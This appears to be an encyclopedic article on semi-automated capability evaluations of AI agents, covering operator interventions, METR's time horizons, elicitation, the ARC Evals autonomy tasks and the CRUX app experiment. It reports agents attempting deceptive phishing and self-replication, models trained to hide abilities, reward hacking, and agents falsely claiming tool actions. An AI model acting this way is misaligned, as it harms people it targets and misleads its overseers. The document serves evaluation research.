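# Semi-automated capability evaluations: measuring what an AI model can do when a person works with it

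## What a semi-automated capability evaluation is

A semi-automated capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, in which a person takes part while the model works. The person may only restart a crashed program, or may share the task with the model from start to finish. Evaluators involve a person because a fully automated test can give a model a score of zero for reasons unrelated to its ability. However, the more the person contributes, the harder it is to tell what the model did.

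A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Tests of what a model tends to do are usually called alignment evaluations, and a model that recognises one may behave well only while the test lasts. This matters less for capability evaluations because, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, a model that completes a task has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. Failure is weaker evidence because the score is the same whether the model lacks the ability or something else stopped it.

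Many capability evaluations now test agents. An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that prompts the model, runs its actions, shows it the results and manages its memory. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, describes a common design in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025). The scaffold gives the model its instructions, the model replies with some commentary and a command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the output. This loop repeats until the model submits the right answer or exhausts its budget. If the model replies without a command, the scaffold sends a stock message telling it to carry on. The full record of the run is called the transcript.

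Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques: better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, generating many answers and choosing the best, and scaffolds in which copies of the model criticise one another. According to the institute, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

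The operator is the person who takes part in the run. An intervention is anything the operator does that changes the course of the run after it has started. An agent's score is an assisted result if the operator intervened and an unassisted result otherwise.

### One practice under several names

"Semi-automated" has no settled definition, and even "automated" varies in meaning. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and colleagues, 2025) uses "automated" for a system in which language models write the test questions. This usage leaves open whether a person attends the run. Writers on oversight distinguish "human-in-the-loop" systems, where a person intervenes directly, from "human-on-the-loop" systems, where a person monitors. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) adds "human-on-the-bridge" for an expert who sets the goals and scoring rules beforehand and then stays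 out of the run.

Other names describe the test more than the person's role in it. Open-world evaluations give an agent a few long tasks in realistic settings and let people clear obstacles. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it. The term "assisted evaluation" comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which proposes that an evaluator first run the agent alone. If the agent misses a pass mark set in advance, a user stands by to approve or reject its actions in a second round, and becomes more involved in each later round until the agent passes. The result is the least user involvement the agent needs to pass. Feng and colleagues designed the procedure to measure autonomy, which they regard as a design choice separate from capability, but evaluators of capability can use the same idea.

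Agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method, long left out people working with the agent. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues complained that evaluations covered only two extremes, chatbots answering questions and agents working with no supervision. People use these systems in ways that fall between these extremes, such as steering a chatbot towards the right answer or confirming an email that an agent has drafted before it is sent. The researchers cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised the score of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, from 0% to over 86% on a set of hard programming problems, and they warn that benchmarks without people might understate how useful agents are. They also caution that tests with people cost a lot and that the score depends partly on the person's skill. By 2026 the gap had narrowed, and Kapoor,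 Kirgis and colleagues described ten open-world evaluations from a literature that had grown quickly over the previous year.

### Three set-ups

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example argument that an AI system cannot give serious help to cyberattackers. It names three ways to run the same kind of task.

In a fully automated evaluation, the agent works alone and a program grades the outcome. Cybersecurity is well suited to this because it has capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The program can grade the exercise by checking whether the agent submitted the right string.

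An automated evaluation with human oversight keeps the task and the automatic grading but adds a person, who may write extra prompts, adjust the scaffold or offer other guidance. Goemans and colleagues note that the evaluator can vary the amount of help to find the minimum the model needs to succeed. This is the closest match to "semi-automated" among the three set-ups.

A human uplift experiment is a randomised trial in which some participants attempt a task with the model, typically through a chat window, and others attempt it without the model. It measures the difference in performance between the two groups, so it does not produce a score for the model alone.

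The set-ups can give different results for the same model. A technically skilled attacker could build an agent that is more capable than the attacker would be typing questions into a chat window, and an uplift trial would miss that danger. An agent test reveals little about what a novice could do with the model's advice. Uplift trials are also expensive, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that study volunteers have the motives or constraints of real attackers.

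### What the operator may contribute

"Human oversight" can refer to many different things an operator might do. The table lists the operator's possible roles in order of how much each contributes, using a capture-the-flag exercise as the example.

| Role | Example | What the operator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the environment | Sets up the practice server and gives the agent its login details | Working conditions, before the run starts |
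| Clearing an incidental obstacle | Restarts a crashed server | Nothing about the solution |
| Choosing among the model's proposals | Picks one of five commands that the model suggests | Judgement, but no new ideas |
| Giving a hint | Tells the agent that the weakness is in the login page | Knowledge of the solution |
| Sharing the work | Writes the attack code for a weakness that the agent found | Part of the solution itself |

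Every role except preparing the environment counts as an intervention. Preparation is excluded because somebody has to build the server for fully automated tests too.

The order is rough, since an expert who picks the best of five commands at each of fifty steps may contribute more than one who gives a single vague hint. What counts as "incidental" also depends on the purpose of the test. If an agent loses track of a password during a programming test, an operator who supplies it again arguably hasn't affected the skill being tested. But in a test of whether agents can manage a project for a week, keeping track of passwords is one of the skills being tested.

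Feng and colleagues have a comparable scale of five user roles, but they built it to describe products, and its terms can be misleading. Their "approver" steps in when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve or needs a signature, which is close to clearing obstacles. Their "consultant" gives feedback and direction, and their "collaborator" shares the work. Their "operator" runs the whole task and calls on the agent only occasionally, which is far more than most operators in an evaluation do.

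### Why automated scores err in both directions

AISI found several causes of low scores when it examined the transcripts behind its own results. It had run nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, ten times each on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, for 6,390 attempts in total. In at least 30% of its attempts, one model failed to engage with the task and repeated that it could not comply, usually by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting answers. AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether that model was able to solve those tasks. Other models tried for a while and then gave up, declaring the task impossible or asking for more information when no user was there to reply. This had almost disappeared in the newest model from each of the two developers, but trouble with safety rules persisted, and 31% of the transcripts from one of those newest models contained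 a usage-policy flag.

Problems in the test environment have the same effect. Programs crash, websites limit how often a visitor may act, and many sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep automated programs out. The order of the tasks can also matter. *AI Agents That Matter* reports that one site in WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of well-known websites, limited how often a user could post. An agent that attempted the posting tasks one after another was much more likely to fail them.

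Small budgets also lower scores, more on some tasks than on others. A budget is usually a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In more recent tests, AISI used a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Attempts in the transcript study had stopped at 2.5 million. Across its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, though its samples were too small to estimate the rates precisely. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, however, all models stopped improving within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks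 systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. More tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

A single attempt is also weak evidence of what a model can do at its best, so evaluators often report the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in several tries. More tries can raise the score considerably. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues cite results for AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

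Only some of these problems need a person to solve them. An automated test can supply a larger budget or more attempts, and a different prompt may get past a refusal. A CAPTCHA or a crash during a ten-day run is harder to plan for.

Automated scores can also be too high. A task precise enough for a program to grade is also precise enough for developers to train models on, and Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out that models may be trained on tasks very like those in the test without gaining the broader skill. An agent's designers can also raise its score without improving that skill, by writing rules for particular test tasks. STeP, the leading agent on WebArena in 2024, contained such rules and scored 35.8%, more than twice the best result in the original WebArena paper. To open a user's profile, for example, it added a fixed ending to the web address. That works on a copy of a website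 that never changes, but it breaks as soon as a real site alters its addresses. Such rules raise scores in tidy test environments because these environments leave out the changes and ambiguities of ordinary work.

Graders also make mistakes. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that the developers of STeP and of another agent, LATS, had marked some wrong solutions as correct. Human reviewers miss defects too. Apple approved an agent-built app whose sound switch did nothing. Adding an operator does not automatically prevent these mistakes, and it can also make a score too high, because the operator may do some of the work.

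### A worked example

Suppose that a task has 20 steps and that an agent does each step correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others. The solve rate, which is the probability that the agent completes the task in one attempt, would be 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 54%. Now let one of the steps be a CAPTCHA that the agent cannot pass. The automated score falls to 0%, and it stays there however often the evaluator repeats the run. If an operator clears that one step, 19 remain:

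solve rate = 0.97^19 ≈ 0.56

The agent now completes the task about 56% of the time and would succeed at least once in three attempts about 92% of the time. It had scored zero because of the CAPTCHA.

An assisted solve rate doesn't show whether the operator removed an incidental obstacle or supplied a skill the agent lacked. If the CAPTCHA in the example were replaced with the hardest part of the task, a step the agent gets right one time in ten, the agent's unassisted solve rate would be 0.1 × 0.56, or just under 6%. If the operator did that step, the assisted solve rate would again be 56%. Only a record of what the operator did can distinguish the two cases.

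### Four views of how much help to allow

Some evaluators would keep the run fully automated and respond to a spurious zero by repairing the test. Others would let an operator clear incidental obstacles but do nothing more, and would record each intervention. More permissive evaluators would let an expert steer the agent, provided that the evaluator measures the help and lowers the result to account for it. Others don't try to isolate the model, and instead measure how a person and the model perform together compared with the same kind of person working without it.

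## The view that evaluation should stay fully automated

Evaluators who hold this view fix a faulty test and rerun the agent from the beginning instead of intervening while it works. Automated runs are easy to repeat, check and compare across models. Better elicitation may also provide much of what an operator would.

### Repeating, comparing and checking

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, maintains one of the best-known automated tests. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, a length of task measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. Agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human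 time. In simple form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

People do a good deal of work before, during and after these runs. METR's staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and correct what METR calls spurious failures, which have an easily fixed cause and don't reflect a real limit of the model. They then launch six independent runs of each task in a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all. This would take a day if nothing went wrong, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and METR has to restart runs. Afterwards, several reviewers examine any run flagged for reward hacking, which means getting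 a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

A fully automated evaluation gives every model the same tasks, with no human operator whose skill or generosity could vary between models. Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In January 2026 METR noted that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the estimate for any single model, though still too imprecise to distinguish a 10% lead from a 20% one.

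Outsiders can check the results too, because METR publishes its data and analysis code. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For the AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28–47% after accounting for failed human attempts.

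Neither analyst had to run an agent. If an operator had helped in some of those runs, both analysts would also have needed a record of the help and a way to correct for it. But recalculating a result is a weaker check than repeating the experiment, and only about 15% of METR's tasks are public, according to METR's March 2026 note. Keeping the rest private prevents developers from training on them, but it also means outsiders can't rerun most of the test.

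### Retries and repeated sampling

The simplest substitute for an operator is to let the agent try again. If an agent's solve rate on a task is p and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a solve rate of 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Retries don't help when the solve rate is zero, as in the earlier CAPTCHA example.

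Real tasks include both kinds. METR reports that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries clearly help with the mixed third. They may also help with some of the tasks it always failed, since an agent with a 10% solve rate has a 53% chance of failing six times in a row.

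A person or an automated method must then identify the successful attempt. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a perfect selector would gain. The study ran each of 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks covering coding, reasoning, medicine, factual accuracy, instruction following and agent tasks. It then compared the best single model on each benchmark with several forms of ideal selection.

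| Method of selection | Average accuracy | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | None |
| Ideal model for each question, without seeing its answers | 88.8% | 54% |
| Best answer when every model answers once | 91.7% | 66% |
| Best answer when every model answers ten times | 95.2% | 82% |

Errors fell by 82%, which the paper's full title presents as the share of model performance that benchmarks miss, but average accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points. Getting ten answers from every model also cost about 55 times as much as using the best single model. Fowler and colleagues expect that a less wasteful procedure, such as stopping at the first correct answer, could achieve the gains for less.

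The larger difficulty is that the selector already has the right answer. It counts a question as solved if any of the 210 answers is correct. Fowler and colleagues state that they assume a judge that makes no errors and costs nothing, which no deployed system has. Such a judge would also give the group credit for lucky guesses. GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks, consists of science questions with four options each, so if 21 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time. Fowler and colleagues report a score of 100% on this benchmark with one answer from each model, against 94% for the best single model. Most of those answers were surely not guesses, but the method cannot distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge.

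Retries therefore work best as a substitute where the agent or its user can recognise success. An attacker who tries a thousand passwords knows which one opened the account, so the best of many attempts fairly measures what that attacker could do. But with a research plan or a medical diagnosis, picking out the good answer may be the hardest part of the task.

### Better scaffolds

An operator who rewords an instruction or suggests a tool is supplying help that the scaffold could have provided from the start. In March 2024 METR measured how much ability such improvements to the scaffold could bring out. It tested agents on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions, with a limit of 500,000 tokens per task. Scores had levelled off by that limit, so a higher one would probably have made little difference.

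METR began with a simple scaffold and GPT-4 as it was before post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. This agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks. With the version OpenAI released in June 2023, the same scaffold reached 30%. METR then changed the format of the agent's commands, improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had a second model choose between possible actions. The score rose to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant, as each of these two figures had a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

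Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. A poor scaffold can therefore make a model look less able than it is. But METR did not find evidence that a scaffold better than its own would greatly improve performance on these tasks, which gives the automated view some support. However, the study did not measure what a person would have added, and it is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023. METR called its results inconclusive and expected considerable room for improvement. It had also included some groups of tasks only after another agent had succeeded on part of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

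If an evaluator tries ten scaffolds and reports the highest score, part of that score is luck. Fowler and colleagues found the same effect when a selector picks the model with the best average over a few runs, which overstated accuracy by 1.2% on average and by as much as 8.7%. METR guards against this by using a separate development set to find the best scaffold, then testing that scaffold on other tasks.

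### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, can bring out abilities that no prompt does. Researchers have tested this on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The evaluators knew what each model could do with the password and tried to get the same performance without it.

They used two kinds of model. The first had ordinary password training. The second had also undergone a form of circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce unwanted output. This made the hidden ability harder to recover. One test had multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, and the other had open-ended programming problems.

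On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model. Techniques that worked included putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the first words of the model's answer. The circuit-broken models were harder, but combining techniques worked fairly well. On the programming problems, only further training succeeded with the circuit-broken models, either on demonstrations of the task or on examples that taught the model to stop refusing. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, was not effective.

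These results favour elicitation before the run over help during it. An operator's hint is in effect an addition to the prompt, and prompting failed on the hardest combination of model and task. But a model deliberately trained to hide an ability is unusual, and results from it may not apply to a model that simply gets stuck.

Fine-tuning also requires good demonstrations, which are scarce for tasks that no model has yet completed, and a level of access to the model that outside evaluators often lack. In its 2024 study, METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service and thought that full access to the model might have produced substantially stronger results. If the demonstrations contain the solution to the task, a fine-tuned model may also have learned the ability from them, much as it could from an operator's hint.

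### A second model in the operator's place

The most direct substitute for a human operator is another model. In METR's 2024 study, the strongest agent generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, called a reward model, picked the one it rated highest. METR made the reward model by taking a copy of the model that proposed the actions and fine-tuning it on 8,947 human ratings. The reward model did the job of an operator who chooses among a model's proposals, but it chose in the same way every time. This method roughly doubled the number of tokens used for the same number of steps.

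The reward model was one of several changes behind the rise from 30% to 38%, so its contribution was small or uncertain. A copy of the agent's model may also make the same mistakes as the agent. If neither detects that a line of attack on a computer system is hopeless, the copy will keep choosing steps along it. An expert might notice and choose something else, but the result would then also reflect the expert's judgement.

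METR's procedure did use human judgement, in ratings collected before the test. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) builds a whole method on collecting human judgement in advance, using the ProofAgent Harness software. Before any run, experts describe the field of work, write situations designed to cause the agent to make mistakes, define several "juror" roles for the models that will score it, and set rules for checking the transcript. The software then holds long conversations with each agent, applies the experts' tests and produces a scored report, with no expert present. Every later run reuses the experts' work, and the judges have the same instructions for every agent.

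Bousetouane tried the method on agents working in finance, healthcare and code generation. The study ran 47 combinations of agent and evaluating model ten times each, for 50 turns per run, or 23,500 turns in total. Some agents claimed to have recorded or updated information without calling the tool for it. Others skipped checks that their instructions required. A program can confirm these faults by comparing the agent's claims and actions with the transcript, so this evidence is firmer than the jurors' scores, which Bousetouane reports separately.

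The author works for ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the software, so independent replication would be valuable. The method's experts also make the test harder and the scoring more discerning, rather than helping the agent as an operator would. Most of the findings concern how reliably agents follow procedures. An agent stopped by a crashed server would still score badly, unless the experts had foreseen the crash and written a rule for it.

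### Expensive runs and real services

All of these substitutes rely on repetition, which becomes expensive as tasks get longer. Estimating a solve rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 runs:

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

That is affordable when a run costs a dollar, but long agent runs can cost far more. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated that its median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile spent $23,000. If one run cost $2,400, 96 runs of a single task would cost about $230,000.

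Evaluators can divide their runs among many different tasks, running each a few times, as METR does with its six runs per task. The average over all the tasks may then be fairly precise even though the estimate for each task is rough. However, this method requires many tasks, and it doesn't show whether an agent can do one particular task, such as carry out a specific attack.

Some tasks are hard to repeat even with a large budget. An agent that publishes an app needs a developer account, and the app store has to review the app. Submitting the same app a hundred times would probably get the account closed. Evaluators can build replicas of such services, but these have the same drawback as WebArena's copied websites.

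The need to automate also affects which tasks a test includes. In 2024 METR chose tasks partly because they were easy to set up and run, and its two exercises from HackTheBox, a training site for hackers, had to be doable without a remote machine. The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and that forecasts based on such tests overestimate what agents can do. METR's own findings support part of this. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when METR scored their work as a whole instead of with automatic checks.

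This objection is more about how tasks are chosen and graded than about the absence of an operator. An evaluator could give an agent a messy task, let it work without help and ask experts to grade the result. That would give up automatic grading but keep the run unassisted.

### The shortage of long tasks

Automated tests are also running short of tasks long enough for the strongest models. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, but only to 31. METR noted in March that none took more than 30 hours.

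To locate the horizon h on the curve described earlier, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. When an agent completes nearly every task, METR can no longer tell from the data where its success rate falls to one half, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR found in March that reasonable alternative curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Since May 2026, its results page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks then in use.

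Adding long tasks is slow because each one needs a human completion time for comparison. If three experts each spend 20 hours on a task, METR pays for 60 hours of skilled work to get one data point, and an expert who fails contributes no completion time. METR already uses estimates where it lacks reliable measurements. Estimates for longer tasks cost less than measurements, but they make the time horizon less certain.

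METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, shows how a test can have fewer tasks as the tasks get harder. In September 2026, METR studied whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR had 10 business days of access for capability testing and used five tasks. One was a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible with a limited budget, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

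In November 2026 METR updated its time-horizon results. The full title of the announcement, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. In one new task, models designed evaluations for AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

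The longer tasks address the gap at the top of the scale, but their measurements are less reliable than those for short tasks because METR relies on estimates of how long people take. The open-ended ones need human graders, which a defender of automated evaluation can accept because grading after a run doesn't affect what the agent did. Interruptions during a run are harder to accommodate. If a login page stops the agent on the eighth day of a ten-day run and nobody may intervene, the evaluator has to fix the test and pay to run the first eight days again, and the next attempt may not reach the same point.

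## The view that the operator should clear only incidental obstacles

Evaluators who hold this view think the operator may remove an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test but may not help with the task itself. They would have someone deal with the login page on the eighth day and let the run continue. In a test of whether an agent can write and release a program, the operator could solve a CAPTCHA but couldn't tell the agent why the program keeps crashing.

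An operator can break this rule by clearing an obstacle that was part of the test, or by giving more help than the obstacle required. For example, an operator who solves a CAPTCHA and then opens the page the agent had been looking for has done some of the agent's searching.

METR, then under a different name, worked roughly this way in 2023 and set out general rules a year later. Academic researchers have since applied the same idea to much longer tasks.

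### The ARC Evals report

METR started as ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In 2023 the team wanted to know how close AI agents were to operating in the outside world without human support. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent with this ability could earn money, spend it on computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed.

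The team built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, Anthropic's model. The simplest could only run commands on a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The other three could also browse the web and hand parts of the task to fresh copies of the model. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. One of the hardest was to get a consenting student's university password by sending a deceptive email. The team considered all 12 tasks easier than operating independently in the real world, so an agent that failed most of them was unlikely to be able to do that.

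The agents normally worked without help, but a human overseer monitored the runs, checked any action that would affect the outside world, and sometimes simulated its result. In the email task, for example, overseers redirected the agent's messages to themselves and decided how the student would reply. Overseers also overrode refusals, because the team was testing what the agents could do rather than what they were willing to do. The team's guidance was to add nothing that would help with the task. Overseers also corrected faults in the team's own software. In one run, the browsing tool presented a text box outside the visible part of the page, so the overseer scrolled the page to let the agent type in it.

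In all 48 runs, an overseer stepped in for another reason only once, when an agent reached a CAPTCHA. The overseer closed the browsing session without solving it, and the agent tried other approaches but didn't complete the task. A CAPTCHA would be incidental in a test of programming skill, but solving it would have been hard to justify in this test, because an agent operating on the internet without human support would meet CAPTCHAs regularly and need a way past them.

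The team had a similar problem with online accounts. Its agents often failed to sign up for services such as email, and the team didn't want this one weakness to decide the result of every task. It therefore tested account creation in some tasks and gave the agents ready-made accounts in most of the others.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email run that Kinniment and colleagues describe in detail, the agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched someone else with the student's name and made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page. It then tried to sign up with two web-hosting companies, but a security check stopped it at one and it kept clicking the wrong part of the page at the other.

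This kind of help makes a failure more informative, because these agents failed even though overseers had dealt with the bugs and refusals they met. However, the result applies only to the four agents that the team built, since clearing obstacles during a run can't make up for a weak scaffold or missing training. The team had done no fine-tuning, and it expected that better scaffolds or further training could produce considerably more capable agents from the same models. Its own results gave some evidence for this, as the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than a pre-release version.

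### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

In March 2024 METR, formerly ARC Evals, published example guidelines on which failures an evaluator should correct. It wanted a score that reflected what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without requiring the evaluator to do all of it first. Someone who stole a model could improve its prompts and tools, so a weakness they could easily fix gives little protection.

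The guidelines sort failures into three categories, mainly by how easy they are to fix.

| Category | Meaning | Examples | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Easy to fix, and the same fix works on almost any task | A bug cuts off part of the instructions; the agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Correct it |
| Real failure | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Leave it |
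| Tradeoff | Easy to fix on this task, but the fix may cause problems on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Correct it as if it were spurious, or try to fix it beforehand and leave any that remain |

METR makes a similar distinction for missing information. It treats a failure as spurious if the model lacked a fact that would help on any task, such as the current date or how its tools work, because the evaluator could put that fact in every prompt. It treats the failure as real if the model lacked a hint about a particular task. By this standard, an operator could tell an agent what day it is but not where to look for the error in its program.

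Bad habits, such as stopping to wait for approval that nobody will give, are harder to classify. METR suggests that a habit is spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could notice and correct it. The habit should also recur, mostly in the same direction. The first test is also a useful check on operators, because an operator who needs expert knowledge to see the problem is probably contributing some of that knowledge when fixing it.

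The evaluator first works through a development set of tasks, addressing the most important causes of failure one by one. This stage ends when no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has addressed every other major type of failure, or the five most important of these if new types keep appearing. The evaluator then runs a separate test set, correcting only spurious failures and any other types they had already decided to correct. Making those decisions on the development set leaves less room to reclassify a failure after seeing how it affects the final score.

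When a spurious failure does occur on the test set, the evaluator may fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the agent continue, or simply count the run as a success. The choice can change the score. Take the agent from the earlier example, which has 20 steps to complete and gets each one right 97% of the time, and suppose that its software crashes after the tenth step of every run. About 74% of runs would reach that point without an error. The three treatments would give these solve rates:

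fix and rerun: 0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

patch and continue: 0.97^10 × 0.97^10 ≈ 0.54

count as a success: 0.97^10 ≈ 0.74

As long as the agent resumes exactly where it stopped, patching gives the same result as rerunning and avoids repeating the first ten steps. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with ten steps it never attempted, which is reasonable only when the remaining work is trivial.

Rerunning can also raise a score if the evaluator misclassifies failures. Suppose that an agent's solve rate is 50% and the evaluator mistakes one in five of its real failures for spurious ones, rerunning each of them once. The measured rate would rise to 55%, because the agent would get a second try at some tasks it had fairly failed:

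0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55

METR was more concerned about scores that were too low. A developer might prefer a dangerous model to look weak, so METR regards it as evidence of gaming if excluding or repeating runs significantly lowers the total score. METR also proposes that a third party read the test-set transcripts to confirm that every failed run has an explanation and that the evaluator had good reason not to correct the failure.

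This review concentrates on failed runs. To guard against undeserved successes, the guidelines let the evaluator alter and rerun a task only if there is a clear bug or people now find the task much easier than before. But they include no instruction for the reviewer to check whether an operator who patched a problem gave the agent more help than it needed. This imbalance makes sense if the main danger is overlooking an ability, but less so for someone who wants to know how much an agent can do without help.

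METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, and it had not tested whether failures fall into these categories or respond to fixes as expected.

### Measuring the best case

METR designed its guidelines for a suite of scored tasks. In their 2026 paper on open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues apply the idea of clearing incidental obstacles to tasks that are too long and expensive to run more than a few times. They ask five questions to decide whether a test belongs in this group:

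- Does it take place in a real setting, with live users or services?
- Would the task take a person days or weeks?
- Are there few enough tasks to examine each one closely?
- May people step in when the agent meets an incidental obstacle, beyond setting up the environment?
- Do the evaluators rely mainly on reading transcripts, instead of calculating an average score?

An evaluation doesn't need to meet every condition. Kapoor and colleagues include two experiments that took place in closed environments. In one, Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*, and in the other it wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. In five of the ten evaluations they surveyed, people only set up the agent. They classify the *Pokémon* experiment inconsistently, citing it as an example of human intervention but listing its human role as set-up only.

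People who hold this view allow help because they want to know the best an agent can do. Measuring average performance takes many runs, but a single success can show that something is possible. Abilities that now require favourable conditions may soon be widespread, and a government or company that learns about them early has time to prepare. The compiler experiment cost about $20,000, so nobody is likely to repeat it hundreds of times. But an operator supervising a single run can deal with each obstacle by hand.

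This argument is strongest when the obstacle is likely to disappear by itself. A bug in a scaffold may be fixed in the next version, but a website that uses CAPTCHAs will probably keep using them, and may introduce harder ones as agents improve. An operator who solves a CAPTCHA still helps to show what the agent can do afterwards, but the result is a poorer guide to what agents will soon do by themselves.

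### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first experiment, CRUX #1, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent combined Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a scaffold that supports long-running tasks. Earlier tests had shown that agents could write software, so the team was more interested in the rest of the process. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's questionnaires and respond to any objections from the company's reviewers.

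The team spent about eight hours of work and $50 preparing a virtual Mac, the accounts the agent would need and a system for recording its actions. It then did two dry runs, which stopped before the agent submitted anything to Apple. The team found several problems with the scaffold in these runs and fixed them before the main run, which left fewer obstacles that an operator would have to clear.

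The team also told the agent that it was being evaluated, that avoidable requests for human help would count against it, and that it could hand some tasks, such as CAPTCHAs, to the human without penalty. The team thought that without this explanation, the agent might have avoided asking for help even when it should. These instructions show that the team had decided on at least some of the permitted help before the run began.

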